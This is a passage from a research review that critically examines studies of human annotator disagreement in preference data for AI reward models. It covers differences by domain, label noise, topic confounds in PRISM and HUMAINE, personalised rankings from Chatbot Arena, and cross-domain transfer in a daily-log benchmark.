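| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | code, maths and factual questions |

Some of these causes are probably more common in some domains than in others. Zhang and colleagues connect aesthetic taste with creative writing, giving the example of a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Refusals are the clearest example of how the mix of prompts affects disagreement. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and safety refusals are a factor in 16% of its diverging pairs but in none of HelpSteer2's.

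Even in a domain with right answers, such as code, annotators can disagree often without differing in taste. If one annotator spots a bug and another misses it, they will disagree even though both want code that works.

The most common cause of disagreement, verbosity, isn't specific to any domain. In one pair of responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response is 356 words long and the other is 53. People could also disagree about the length of a recipe or a Python function. If causes like this account for most disagreement, the differences between domains may be modest.

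Zhang and colleagues also looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. They trained a model to predict the distribution of people's scores for an answer, and used it to pick the 50 prompts whose answers seemed most likely to get both the lowest and the highest scores. Some language models complied with 21 of the 50 while others refused, and another eight were underspecified. This suggests that disagreement is concentrated in requests that a language model might refuse. However, the prediction model that picked these prompts is only moderately good at recognising pairs of answers that people disagree about, with an AUC of 0.65.

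### One right answer or many

If having a right answer produces agreement, people should disagree less on prompts that have one. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports an early result that seems to support this. Three annotators sorted the prompts for 150 pairs of answers, 25 from each of six datasets, into those with a single correct answer and those with several. They also guessed how ten people would divide between the two answers in each pair. A reward model's predictions correlated with these guesses at 0.80 on the 44 single-answer prompts and at 0.57 on the other 106.

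This result shows how well a reward model matches guesses, though, not how much people disagree. A model that is bad at judging open questions would have a low correlation on them even if everybody agreed about the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because the reward model had been trained on four of the six datasets. Those four supplied 34 of the 44 single-answer prompts but only 66 of the 106 others. Within those four, the correlation is 0.84 for single-answer prompts and 0.69 for the others, and with so few pairs this gap could be chance.

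Correctness can settle which of two answers is better only when one of them is wrong. To study preferences in code when both answers are correct, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem but differ in one respect: the number of comments, the division into functions, the efficiency of the algorithm, or readability. Seventy-three people with a background in software engineering rated the pairs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with three people rating each pair.

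Two developers who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if both had picked numbers at random. For comments the difference was 1.93, so one developer's rating was almost useless for predicting another's. They agreed most on readability, where the difference was 1.49. For one pair that generates Fibonacci numbers, two raters preferred the version with few comments, and the third strongly preferred the one with a comment on nearly every step.

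These figures probably exaggerate how much developers disagree in practice. Each pair came with a caption such as "minimal commenting" or "extensive commenting", which may have led people to rate commenting in general rather than the code in front of them. The random benchmark also assumes people use the whole scale evenly. And ordinary coding data contains many pairs in which one answer fails. In the three code settings Mittal and colleagues studied, the majority of annotators agreed with the original developer on 67% to 83% of pairs.

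Agreement about stories can be just as low. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written by language models to the same premise. Any two students preferred the same story 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of annotators, was 0.04. The students agreed a little more about which story showed more empathy (59.2%, alpha 0.19).

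The paper argues that the students read carefully and wanted different things. Some of its evidence is weak. All seven agreed on at least three pairs where the difference in quality was clear, but they would have agreed on about one of the 60 pairs by choosing at random. The differences between individual students are more convincing. One preferred the story by the newer, reasoning-trained model in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%. With 60 pairs each, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so at least some of the disagreement reflects consistent differences between readers.

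When people compare two pieces of working code or two competent stories, their agreement is close to chance. This suggests that agreement depends more on the pair of answers than on the domain. People agree when one answer fails at the task, and they often disagree when both succeed and differ in style. If so, domains differ mainly in how many pairs of each kind they contain.

### How far apart the answers are

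Under the formula for choices, agreement depends heavily on which pairs are selected. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and disagrees only because of noise. With a score gap of 2 between two answers, each person picks the better one 88% of the time, and two people agree on 79% of such pairs. With a gap of 0.5, those figures fall to 62% and 53%. A domain where language models vary widely in quality will therefore look like one where people share the same tastes.

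In research on stories, for example, an earlier study used the same scale of psychological depth to rate stories by Reddit users and by 2023 language models, many of them weak. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would mean that another panel would give the same averages. In the newer study, which covered the same domain but used only stories from stronger models, the comparable figure was about 0.27. The two studies collected judgements differently, but the narrower range of quality plausibly explains most of the drop. This also means that agreement figures go out of date, since there are fewer clear differences in quality for people to agree on once all the models are good at a task.

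One result counts against this explanation. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) sorted MultiPref's pairs by the difference in quality between the two models that wrote the answers. The experts' majority label differed from the crowdworkers' on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% of pairs from the most unequal ones, where we would expect less disagreement. But this is a weak test, because the better model sometimes writes the worse answer, so the difference between two models is a poor guide to the difference between two particular answers. Jha also compared groups rather than individuals.

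### Agreement after cleaning

The largest comparison across domains shows almost no difference in agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents 40,476 labelled pairs in four subsets and reports agreement for each subset, using the same weighted kappa as Zhang and colleagues.

| Subset | Pairs | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 0.894 |
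| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 |

Wang and colleagues removed most of the disagreement before calculating these figures, which show almost perfect agreement in every domain, and as much about general requests as about code. Three to five annotators labelled each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the rest. They then dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that an annotator had missed something important.

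Suppose five people give the labels −3, −3, −2, 2 and 3. They are split three to two, and most of them feel strongly. The filter keeps only −3, −3 and −2, so the pair enters the dataset looking nearly unanimous. The second step cannot remove such pairs, because at least three of any five labels fall on the same side of zero, and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart. A pair with five labels therefore always stays in the dataset, however evenly people divide.

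Filtering the labels this way greatly raises kappa. If five annotators ignored the answers and picked among the six options at random, the three labels that survived would still have a weighted kappa of about 0.82 or 0.89, depending on whether the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point or two. With three annotators, where the filter can only drop whole pairs, the values would be 0.76 and 0.83. The published figures are barely higher. The annotators weren't necessarily guessing, but we can infer very little about how much they disagreed from a kappa of 0.9 in every subset.

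HelpSteer2 shows the same effect in real data. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.39 in the unfiltered labels, while Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for a similarly filtered version. Some of the difference may come from the type of label, since the first figure is based on differences between helpfulness scores and the second on direct comparisons.

The lower kappa for the Multilingual subset is also hard to interpret. A different company supplied its annotators, and they chose mild labels more often, which by itself tends to lower kappa. A calculation from the published kappas and the spread of the labels shows that two retained labels typically differ by about one point in all four subsets.

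Instructions can also create agreement. Wang and colleagues told the Code annotators to check whether the code had sufficient comments and followed established styles. Mokhova and colleagues found that developers disagree about comments more than about any of the other three features they tested. A rule about comments replaces each annotator's own taste, so agreement in the Code subset partly measures how well annotators followed the rule.

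Annotators had to meet different requirements for each subset too: a relevant degree for STEM, work experience in software for Code, and fluency in the language for Multilingual. Jha found 2,885 pairs in MultiPref where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even in these relatively easy cases, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. If experts label one domain and crowdworkers another, any difference between the domains could come from a difference between the two groups.

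### Engineering and cooking

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report a small study in which people disagreed more about engineering answers than cooking answers, the opposite of the usual guess. To check an LLM judge against people, they asked volunteers to compare a language model's answer with one from Reddit, for 60 questions from an engineering forum and 60 from a cooking forum. Three volunteers judged each set. Leaving out ties, they agreed 69.3% of the time on engineering and 77.2% on cooking.

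The difference is only a little larger than its standard error, which is about 6 percentage points even before allowing for the ties. It also shrinks after correction for chance, to a kappa of 0.25 for engineering and 0.30 for cooking. From these values, chance agreement works out at about 59% in engineering and 67% in cooking. That would happen if the volunteers favoured one source, the model or the Reddit users, more consistently for cooking. Some of the extra agreement about cooking may therefore reflect a general preference for one source.

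The volunteers didn't need any expertise. Most people have cooked and can tell whether advice about a roast sounds sensible, but fewer can spot a mistake in advice about a load-bearing beam. People who can't tell which answer is right have to go by style or guess. So the disagreement about engineering could come from a lack of knowledge, in which case engineers might agree more than cooks do. But Jha found that MultiPref's two experts gave different labels on half of all pairs, so expertise doesn't guarantee agreement.

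### A cleaner design

Studies of taste in images come closer to isolating the effect of domain. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) showed different groups of people images of faces, landscapes, building exteriors, interiors and artworks. People within a group agreed strongly about faces and landscapes and much less about the other three. The pattern was the same whether people rated the images or had to press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018).

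Because each group saw only one kind of image, the groups might have differed in other ways. Vessel and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors, the two best-matched domains. Agreement was again higher for landscapes. People were equally consistent with their own earlier ratings in both domains, so carelessness in rating buildings can't explain the result. The difference must come from people's tastes or from the choice of images. A set that mixed mountain lakes with rubbish tips, for example, would produce more agreement than one with only mountain lakes.

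A comparable study of AI answers would have the same people judge pairs from several domains. They would need to be competent in all of them, so the study might recruit programmers and ask them about recipes and short stories as well as code. The instructions and response options would also have to be the same for every domain. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that finer rating scales produce more variation than a choice between two options, and that unclear guidelines reduce consistency. The study should also show some pairs twice to measure each person's inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead estimates this from a person's ratings of prompts on the same theme.

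Choosing comparable pairs of answers is the hardest part. Matching the domains on how evenly people split would be a mistake, because it would remove the difference the study is meant to measure. One solution is to extend the method Mokhova and colleagues used for code, and write two correct answers to each prompt that differ in a single feature, such as length. If the long answer is always twice the length of the short one, whether it explains a recipe or a function, then the domains differ in subject but not in how far apart the answers are. Researchers could then estimate how much people vary in the weight they give to length in each domain, which can't be determined from an agreement rate.

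The study would also have to be much larger than the one on engineering and cooking. With three annotators per pair, reliably detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in agreement would take roughly 650 pairs per domain instead of 60. With seven people, an estimate of how much tastes vary has a standard error of more than half its value, however many pairs they read. With 100 people, the standard error falls to about 14% of the estimate.

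*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows what can go wrong with a small panel. Three people rated the emojis that several language models had chosen for a set of sentences. Everyone rated everything, which made it possible to work out how reliable the models' average scores were:

G = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sr)/n_r + σ²(ps)/n_p + σ²(psr)/(n_p·n_r)]

Here σ²(s) is the real variation between models, n_r is the number of raters and n_p is the number of sentences. The second term in the brackets, σ²(sr)/n_r, comes from raters favouring different models, so only adding raters, not sentences, reduces it. G was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect reliability. Leaving out one of the three raters moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and leaving out another moved it to last.

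It is practical to collect judgements from a large panel. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgements for each example in a set of open-ended requests, and people were widely split on many pairs of responses. The requests include creative writing, brainstorming and explaining concepts, so the same approach could compare how much people disagree in each of these categories. It could not compare them with questions that have a single right answer, which the study excluded.

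The data for a rough comparison often already exists, but publishers combine the domains before reporting agreement. *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) had two groups of annotators judge Indonesian answers in ten categories, from maths to creative writing. It reports one agreement figure for relevance (0.965) and one for fluency (0.862), each covering all ten categories, although all twelve models it tested predicted people's choices better in creative writing than in coding. Other datasets, such as PRISM, can't be used for this comparison because, as Jha points out, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people judged the same pair.

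## How much apparent disagreement is noise, or a difference in what people ask?

Two people can label answers differently even if their tastes are the same. Either might have chosen differently on another day, and where people write their own prompts, the two may have been judging answers to quite different questions. Both problems make the case for fitting reward models to individuals look stronger than it is. The second also makes a difference between domains look like a difference between people.

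### Scoring the same answer twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't reflect a preference. They borrow the idea of a non-attitude from survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a question months later, which suggests they had no opinion to report.

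Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in preference data by comparing the scores that the same annotator gave to similar material in two datasets. In PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), up to four language models answer a participant's opening prompt, and the participant rates each answer on a slider that records a score from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100.

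Two prompts counted as similar if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts, was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. An annotator's scores for two similar items counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
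| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

The two PRISM rates are hard to reconcile. If only 20% of the pairs conflict, the median annotator's conflict rate should be well below 56%, unless a few people supplied most of the consistent pairs. In an appendix where they varied the threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 43,933 similar pairs at 0.9, rather than 683, and 55% of the 43,933 conflicted. The median probably comes from this larger pool.

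That pool is close in size to the 42,306 pairs of different answers to the same opening prompt that Kirk and colleagues count in PRISM. The conflict rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the threshold is loose (0.6) or requires identical prompts, as we would expect if most of the prompts were identical. If this reading is right, the 56% mostly reflects the ordinary preferences that PRISM was designed to collect, with the typical participant scoring two different answers to the same question at least 15 points apart.

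Different answers also account for much of the smaller pool. Of the 136 conflicts, only 65 involved the same answer to the same prompt, and only 44 involved the same model as well. These 44 are the best evidence of noise in PRISM. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The average gap in the 44 cases is 35 points, but it was bound to be large because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with a gap of at least 15. They don't report how often people gave identical answers similar scores.

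Kirk and colleagues identified all 44 cases in which a participant's prompt drew identical answers, usually from two related models. The scores for these identical answers differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median difference of 1 point. People therefore seem quite consistent when they see the same text twice on one screen, although this doesn't show that they would give it the same score a week later.

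Inconsistent scores also do less damage to a reward model than they might seem to, because people who are generous, whether by habit or because of their mood, score both answers to a prompt higher, and this doesn't change which one they prefer. Neither dataset can be used to measure how often people change their choice when they see the same pair again.

### Similar prompts that ask for different things

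The PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. For four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records its pupils' grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about them. Annotators rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, which seems reasonable. About 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are differences of this kind, where annotators gave the higher rating to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues judged more harmful.

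The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a better test.

| Request | Mean harm ratings of the two wordings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to look for weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

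Most people rated both Goldman Sachs questions near zero because they are so harmless, which leaves little room for inconsistency. For the app, the two averages are almost equal, so people who changed their rating must have moved in both directions, which looks like noise. For the reactor, the averages differ by 15 points, so many annotators must have reacted to the wording in the same way, perhaps because one version mentions ignoring alarms and sounds worse. Adding annotators would average out the inconsistency for the app but not for the reactor.

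The amount of noise seems to depend on the prompt, and it may be greatest where the judgement is hard. That alone could make inter-annotator agreement differ between domains. But we can't tell from three pairs of prompts, all about harm, how large the effect is for code or creative writing. Of the 44 PRISM cases, 18 are greetings, thanks and other small talk, but we can't calculate a rate for each type of prompt without knowing how many such exchanges people scored consistently.

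In a second analysis of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that annotator's ratings. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in this ratio, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth. Age, education, politics and the other traits they tested predicted almost none of the variation. This suggests consistency depends much more on the subject than on the person. However, even a perfectly consistent annotator will give varied ratings within a theme that contains both mild and shocking prompts, so some of the difference between themes must come from the choice of prompts.

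Dropping the least consistent annotators to reduce noise can remove a point of view along with the errors. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Keeping only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

Noise is a bigger problem for personalised reward models than for pooled ones. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of annotators, but a model fitted to one person's few dozen labels has much less to average over.

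### Who asks about what

The second confound, a difference in what people ask, would exist even if everyone labelled perfectly. Suppose older people ask about health 80% of the time and technology 20%, and younger people do the reverse. Suppose also that everyone has the same tastes, preferring model X to model Y in 70% of comparisons about health and 40% of comparisons about technology. Older people will then choose X in 64% of their comparisons, and younger people in 46%. Researchers who recorded age but not topic would conclude that the two groups want different things.

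PRISM's design lets us see how far people's questions differ. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations: two on anything, two on something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Participants chose the type of conversation before writing their own opening prompt.

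Kirk and colleagues sorted the prompts into 22 topics by computer, leaving about 30% unsorted. The type of conversation strongly affected the topic. Unguided conversations tended to be about recipes, travel or popular culture, values-guided ones about relationships, jobs or religion, and controversy-guided ones about abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict.

The topics people raised also varied with who they were. Kirk and colleagues predicted each topic from the type of conversation and the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. Of the coefficients for personal characteristics, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people talked more about gender than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

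These are tendencies, and people of all kinds still raised most topics. For instance, seven of the fourteen participants who asked whether God exists were religious. When Kirk and colleagues grouped near-identical prompts, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. But the tendencies cast doubt on Fradkin and colleagues' assumption, in their analysis of Arena votes, that people's tastes are unrelated to what they ask.

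The ranking of the 21 models depended on the type of conversation as well as the people. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Rankings also changed with region. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7b fell seven places among those in Asia. Because the type of conversation also affects the ranking, these regional changes may not reflect cultural differences in taste.

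Kirk and colleagues point out that groups can seem to prefer different models because they ask about different things. For example, men might ask more about aliens, and GPT-4 might know little about aliens, so men would seem to dislike GPT-4. To reduce this problem, they calculated the rankings from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. This prevents one region from having a larger share of controversial conversations than another, but the topics may still differ, with one region discussing abortion and another immigration.

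The regional samples are also small. PRISM's codebook lists 118 participants in Africa and 60 in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that the order of the top ten models varied widely even between random samples of 100 people. A change of seven places could therefore come from different tastes, different topics or chance.

Comparing people who judged the same text removes differences in what they asked. PRISM wasn't designed for this, but in 40 cases two or more participants happened to receive the same answer to the same prompt. Their scores differed by 35 points on average, compared with 5.8 when the same person scored identical answers. At first sight this is strong evidence of personal taste, since neither topic nor model can explain it.

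However, many of the 40 cases are greetings. Eight people scored the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. It seems more likely that they used the slider differently, or had no opinion and put it anywhere, than that they disagreed this much about greetings. A few cases are more interesting. When a model answered "Does God exist?" with just "yes", one person gave it 71 and two gave it 17. But there are far too few of these cases to tell differences in taste from differences in how people score.

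### Rankings from 59 votes

If tastes differ between people, different people should rank language models differently. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested this on public data from Chatbot Arena. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. They compared each personal ranking with the overall ranking, counting only models that the user had voted on.

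Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models for each user by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to that user's votes, and again using Elo, a rating system from chess in which every model starts at 1,000 points and takes points from its opponent when it wins. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 for Elo and 0.04 for Bradley–Terry, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users and "actively misleading" for some.

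Each user cast too few votes to rank the models reliably. The average user wrote 59 different prompts, and there were 20 models, so a typical user never compared most of the 190 possible pairs and saw each model in only about six comparisons. Some of those were ties. Kirk and colleagues report that 31% of votes in a larger Arena set were ties. At that rate, each model would have about four decisive results per user, and even a much better model can easily lose two of them.

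It is possible to estimate roughly how well such a ranking would do if everyone had exactly the same tastes. Suppose a model one standard deviation better than average beats an average model two times in three. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the true strengths then have a standard deviation of 0.69. With six comparisons per model, the error in each estimated strength is about 0.87. The expected correlation between the estimated and true strengths is

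0.69 / √(0.69² + 0.87²) ≈ 0.62

The estimate is about 0.55 with four comparisons per model, and about 0.46 for a user with the minimum of 25 votes, even without ties. The observed 0.43 is somewhat lower, so real differences between users could account for part of the distance from 1, but much of it could be noise. The estimate depends on the assumed spread of model strengths, and with a wider spread, more of that distance would be due to differences in taste.

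Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but the important comparison is with the correlations expected if all users shared the same tastes. They could estimate these by keeping each user's actual match-ups, simulating the winners from the overall ranking, rebuilding the personal rankings, and recomputing the correlations.

PRISM gives an idea of how unstable the rankings might be. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of ten participants comparing 21 models, almost any model could come out near the top, even though each group supplied about 283 comparisons, nearly five times as many as a typical user in *Personalized Benchmarking*.

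The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is a further warning, because both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but a simpler explanation is that it is more sensitive to small samples. If a model wins its only comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite, so it can finish above a model that won eight out of ten. Under Elo, a single win over an equally rated opponent adds just 16 points. This difference alone may not explain an average correlation so close to zero, so there may also be a problem with how the scores were fitted.

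### Topic, style or person?

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict a user's ratings of the models from the user's prompts. They described each user with 10 numbers for the topics they asked about and 768 for their writing style, including how formal it was and whether it used full sentences. They trained neural networks on 97 users and tested them on the other 18. As a baseline, they used the average ratings as the prediction for every user.

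| Ratings to predict | Error of the average | Error from topic and style |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.688 | 0.450 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.510 | 0.450 |

Errors are in standard deviations, so the Elo result is a 35% reduction in error. If it holds up, personal rankings can't be pure noise, because nobody can predict noise from a prompt. But the reported error is probably too low, because Gârbacea and colleagues chose the network design that had the lowest error on the same 18 users it was tested on. With 778 inputs and 97 training users, the search could easily have found a design that suited those 18 by luck.

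The choice of baseline may also have helped the Elo networks. Error is measured as the average absolute difference, which is lowest when the prediction is the median. The networks trained on a loss function that pushes them towards medians, while the baseline used the mean.

Even a real gain wouldn't show that tastes are personal, because neither the topic features nor the style features describe what a user likes in an answer. The main results combine the two sets, with no test of either alone. If most of the gain came from topic, the finding would be that some models are better at history and others at code, and that users differ in how much they ask about each. Style may also partly reflect topic, because people who paste in error messages tend not to write full sentences.

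Testing topic and style separately would be a start. A stronger test would split each user's votes by topic and check whether, for example, some of a user's votes on history predict the rest of that user's history votes better than other people's history votes do. With 59 votes per user, there would rarely be enough on any one topic.

### Age, or what older people ask about

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses enough data to reduce the problem of noise. The three work for Prolific, which recruits people for paid research, and their project, HUMAINE, collected judgements of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and compared the models on four qualities.

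HUMAINE recruited 22 demographic groups, defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country. Each group made at least 1,848 comparisons, so an average model appeared about 130 times per group, compared with about six times per user in *Personalized Benchmarking*.

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement between groups as the average distance between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank. This average was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many models in the middle of the table have nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference can move a model several places. But it is hard to see why this would affect age twice as much as ethnicity.

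Petrova and colleagues conclude that preferences differ by age. Their statistical model gives model i the following advantage over model j:

advantage = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

Here θ is a model's overall strength, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Estimating the three adjustments together can keep an effect of politics out of the age adjustment. But there is no term for topic, so if older people ask more about health and Magistral is weak on health, the age adjustment will include the effect of topic.

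After the study, GPT-4.1 sorted the conversations into 41 domains. The largest were health (12.9%), sport (8.8%) and technology (8.1%). Petrova and colleagues used these labels only to describe the dataset. They don't report which topics each age group chose or the rankings within each topic.

One result from Petrova and colleagues may reflect differences in the topics people asked about. When participants compared how well the models had performed the task, those over 55 declared a tie 39% of the time, compared with 32% for those under 35. On communication style, the age groups declared ties about equally often. The researchers suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. Another possibility is that older people more often asked questions that both models could answer well.

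The conversation also limits what people can have a preference about. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. A conversation about football may give them nothing on which to judge a model's ethics. If one group raises sensitive subjects more often, it will appear to have stronger views about safety for that reason alone.

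### What a control for topic would test

HUMAINE's labels make a simple control possible. For a conversation about topic t, add a third term to the equation:

advantage = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3 + (vᵢ(t) − vⱼ(t))

The new term lets each model be better on some topics than on others, by the same amount for everyone. If the age adjustments then shrink towards zero, the groups mostly differed in what they asked. If the adjustments hardly change, people of different ages judge models differently even on the same topic. Adding an adjustment for each combination of age and topic would show whether the age gap depends on the domain, which is a group-level version of the person-by-domain interaction.

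Controlling for topic only accounts for differences in what people ask that the topic labels capture. A question about a marathon plan and one about arthritis both count as health, but younger people are more likely to ask the first. Such differences within a topic would still affect the age adjustment. Finer topics would help, but 28 models and 41 domains already require more than 1,100 estimates.

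Whether to make the adjustment depends on the decision. A company choosing one existing model for a service for retired people should use the unadjusted ranking, because it cares how well the model answers the questions retired people ask. A developer deciding whether to personalise a reward model should use the adjusted ranking, because a pooled reward model can already pick up differences between topics from the prompt.

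Giving everyone the same prompts and answers would completely remove the confound from differences in what people ask. But people would then judge answers to questions they never wanted to ask, and may have no real preference between them, which could make their judgments noisier. A study could measure this by having each participant judge answers to their own prompts and to other participants' prompts, with some pairs of each kind shown twice. If people contradict themselves more often on other people's prompts, then studies with assigned prompts overstate the noise in people's preferences when they use a language model for themselves.

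## Does a person's taste carry over from one domain to another?

A developer may know that Ana likes short answers about code. Whether that helps when she asks about a lease depends on the person-by-domain interaction, γ. If γ is small, one profile per user works in every domain. If it is large, the developer has to keep a separate profile for each domain, and knows almost nothing about what a user will prefer in a new one.

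### What a profile from another domain is worth

In domain d, person u departs from the average taste by β(u) + γ(u,d). If there are many domains, and a person's γ in one is unrelated to their γ in another, then the correlation between people's departures in any two domains is

ρ = σ²(β) / (σ²(β) + σ²(γ))

where σ² is the variance between people. At ρ = 1, everyone leans the same way in every domain. At ρ = 0, a person's taste in code is no guide to their taste in advice. With only a few domains the correlation can even be negative. It is −1 in scenario C, where the two camps swap sides.

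Estimates that Fradkin and colleagues made from Arena votes give a rough idea of what ρ means in practice. They found that people's weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.30, or a variance of 0.09. When two answers differ in length by one standard deviation, the longer one has a 0.6 chance of winning. Estimating a person's weight from a single such vote gives an error variance of about 1 / (0.6 × 0.4), or 4.2, which is 46 times the variance between people. So n votes in a domain account for about n / (n + 46) of the variation in people's tastes there, while perfect knowledge of their tastes in one other domain accounts for ρ². Setting these equal gives the number of votes that a perfect profile from another domain could replace.

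| Correlation between domains (ρ) | Votes in the new domain that the old profile replaces |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 82 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between domains, knowing a person's taste in the old domain is only as informative as having fifteen of their votes in the new one. That is still useful, because hardly any of the Arena users in *Personalized Benchmarking* had voted even 25 times.

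### Daily logs from 42 people

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, set out to test whether preferences in one part of life help to predict preferences in another. For their benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, 42 people logged meals, work, shopping, entertainment and other events for 28 to 44 days. Each person also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, sorted into seven areas of life and an eighth group that spans several areas. A language model reads a person's log and predicts their answers. The 54 models averaged 34.8% accuracy without the log and 47.2% with it, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

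The cross-domain test has two designs. In the drop-one design, the model gets the log without one area's events. In the keep-only design, it gets only one area's events, plus a few that fit no area. The table shows how much accuracy on an area's questions fell when the log lacked that area's events.

| Area removed | GPT-5 (average of three sizes) | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | −12.8 | −15.5 | −10.5 |
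| Work and study | −6.8 | −10.8 | −7.5 |
| Shopping | −6.4 | −6.9 | −4.1 |
| Food and dining | −6.0 | −6.2 | −3.5 |
| Commuting and travel | −5.0 | −8.8 | −5.8 |
| Social life and wellbeing | −2.5 | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Daily routine | −0.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 |

Leisure also ranked first in the keep-only design, where leisure events alone raised the GPT-5 models' accuracy on leisure questions by 20.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leisure is "the dominant transfer source".

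That conclusion doesn't follow, because both figures measure how well leisure events predict leisure preferences. To measure transfer, we would need to know how much worse a model does on questions about another area, such as food, when it can't see the leisure events. The models answered all 100 questions in every condition, so these results should exist, but the paper reports results only for questions about the same area as the removed events.

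The diagonal gives weak evidence of transfer. Leisure events alone raise accuracy on leisure questions by 20.8 points, and removing them from the whole log lowers it by 12.8. If the whole log is at least as useful for these questions as the leisure events alone, the other events would still raise accuracy by about 8 points. That assumption is doubtful, because GPT-5 did slightly worse over all questions with the whole log (43.4%) than with only the first 14 days of it (44.7%).

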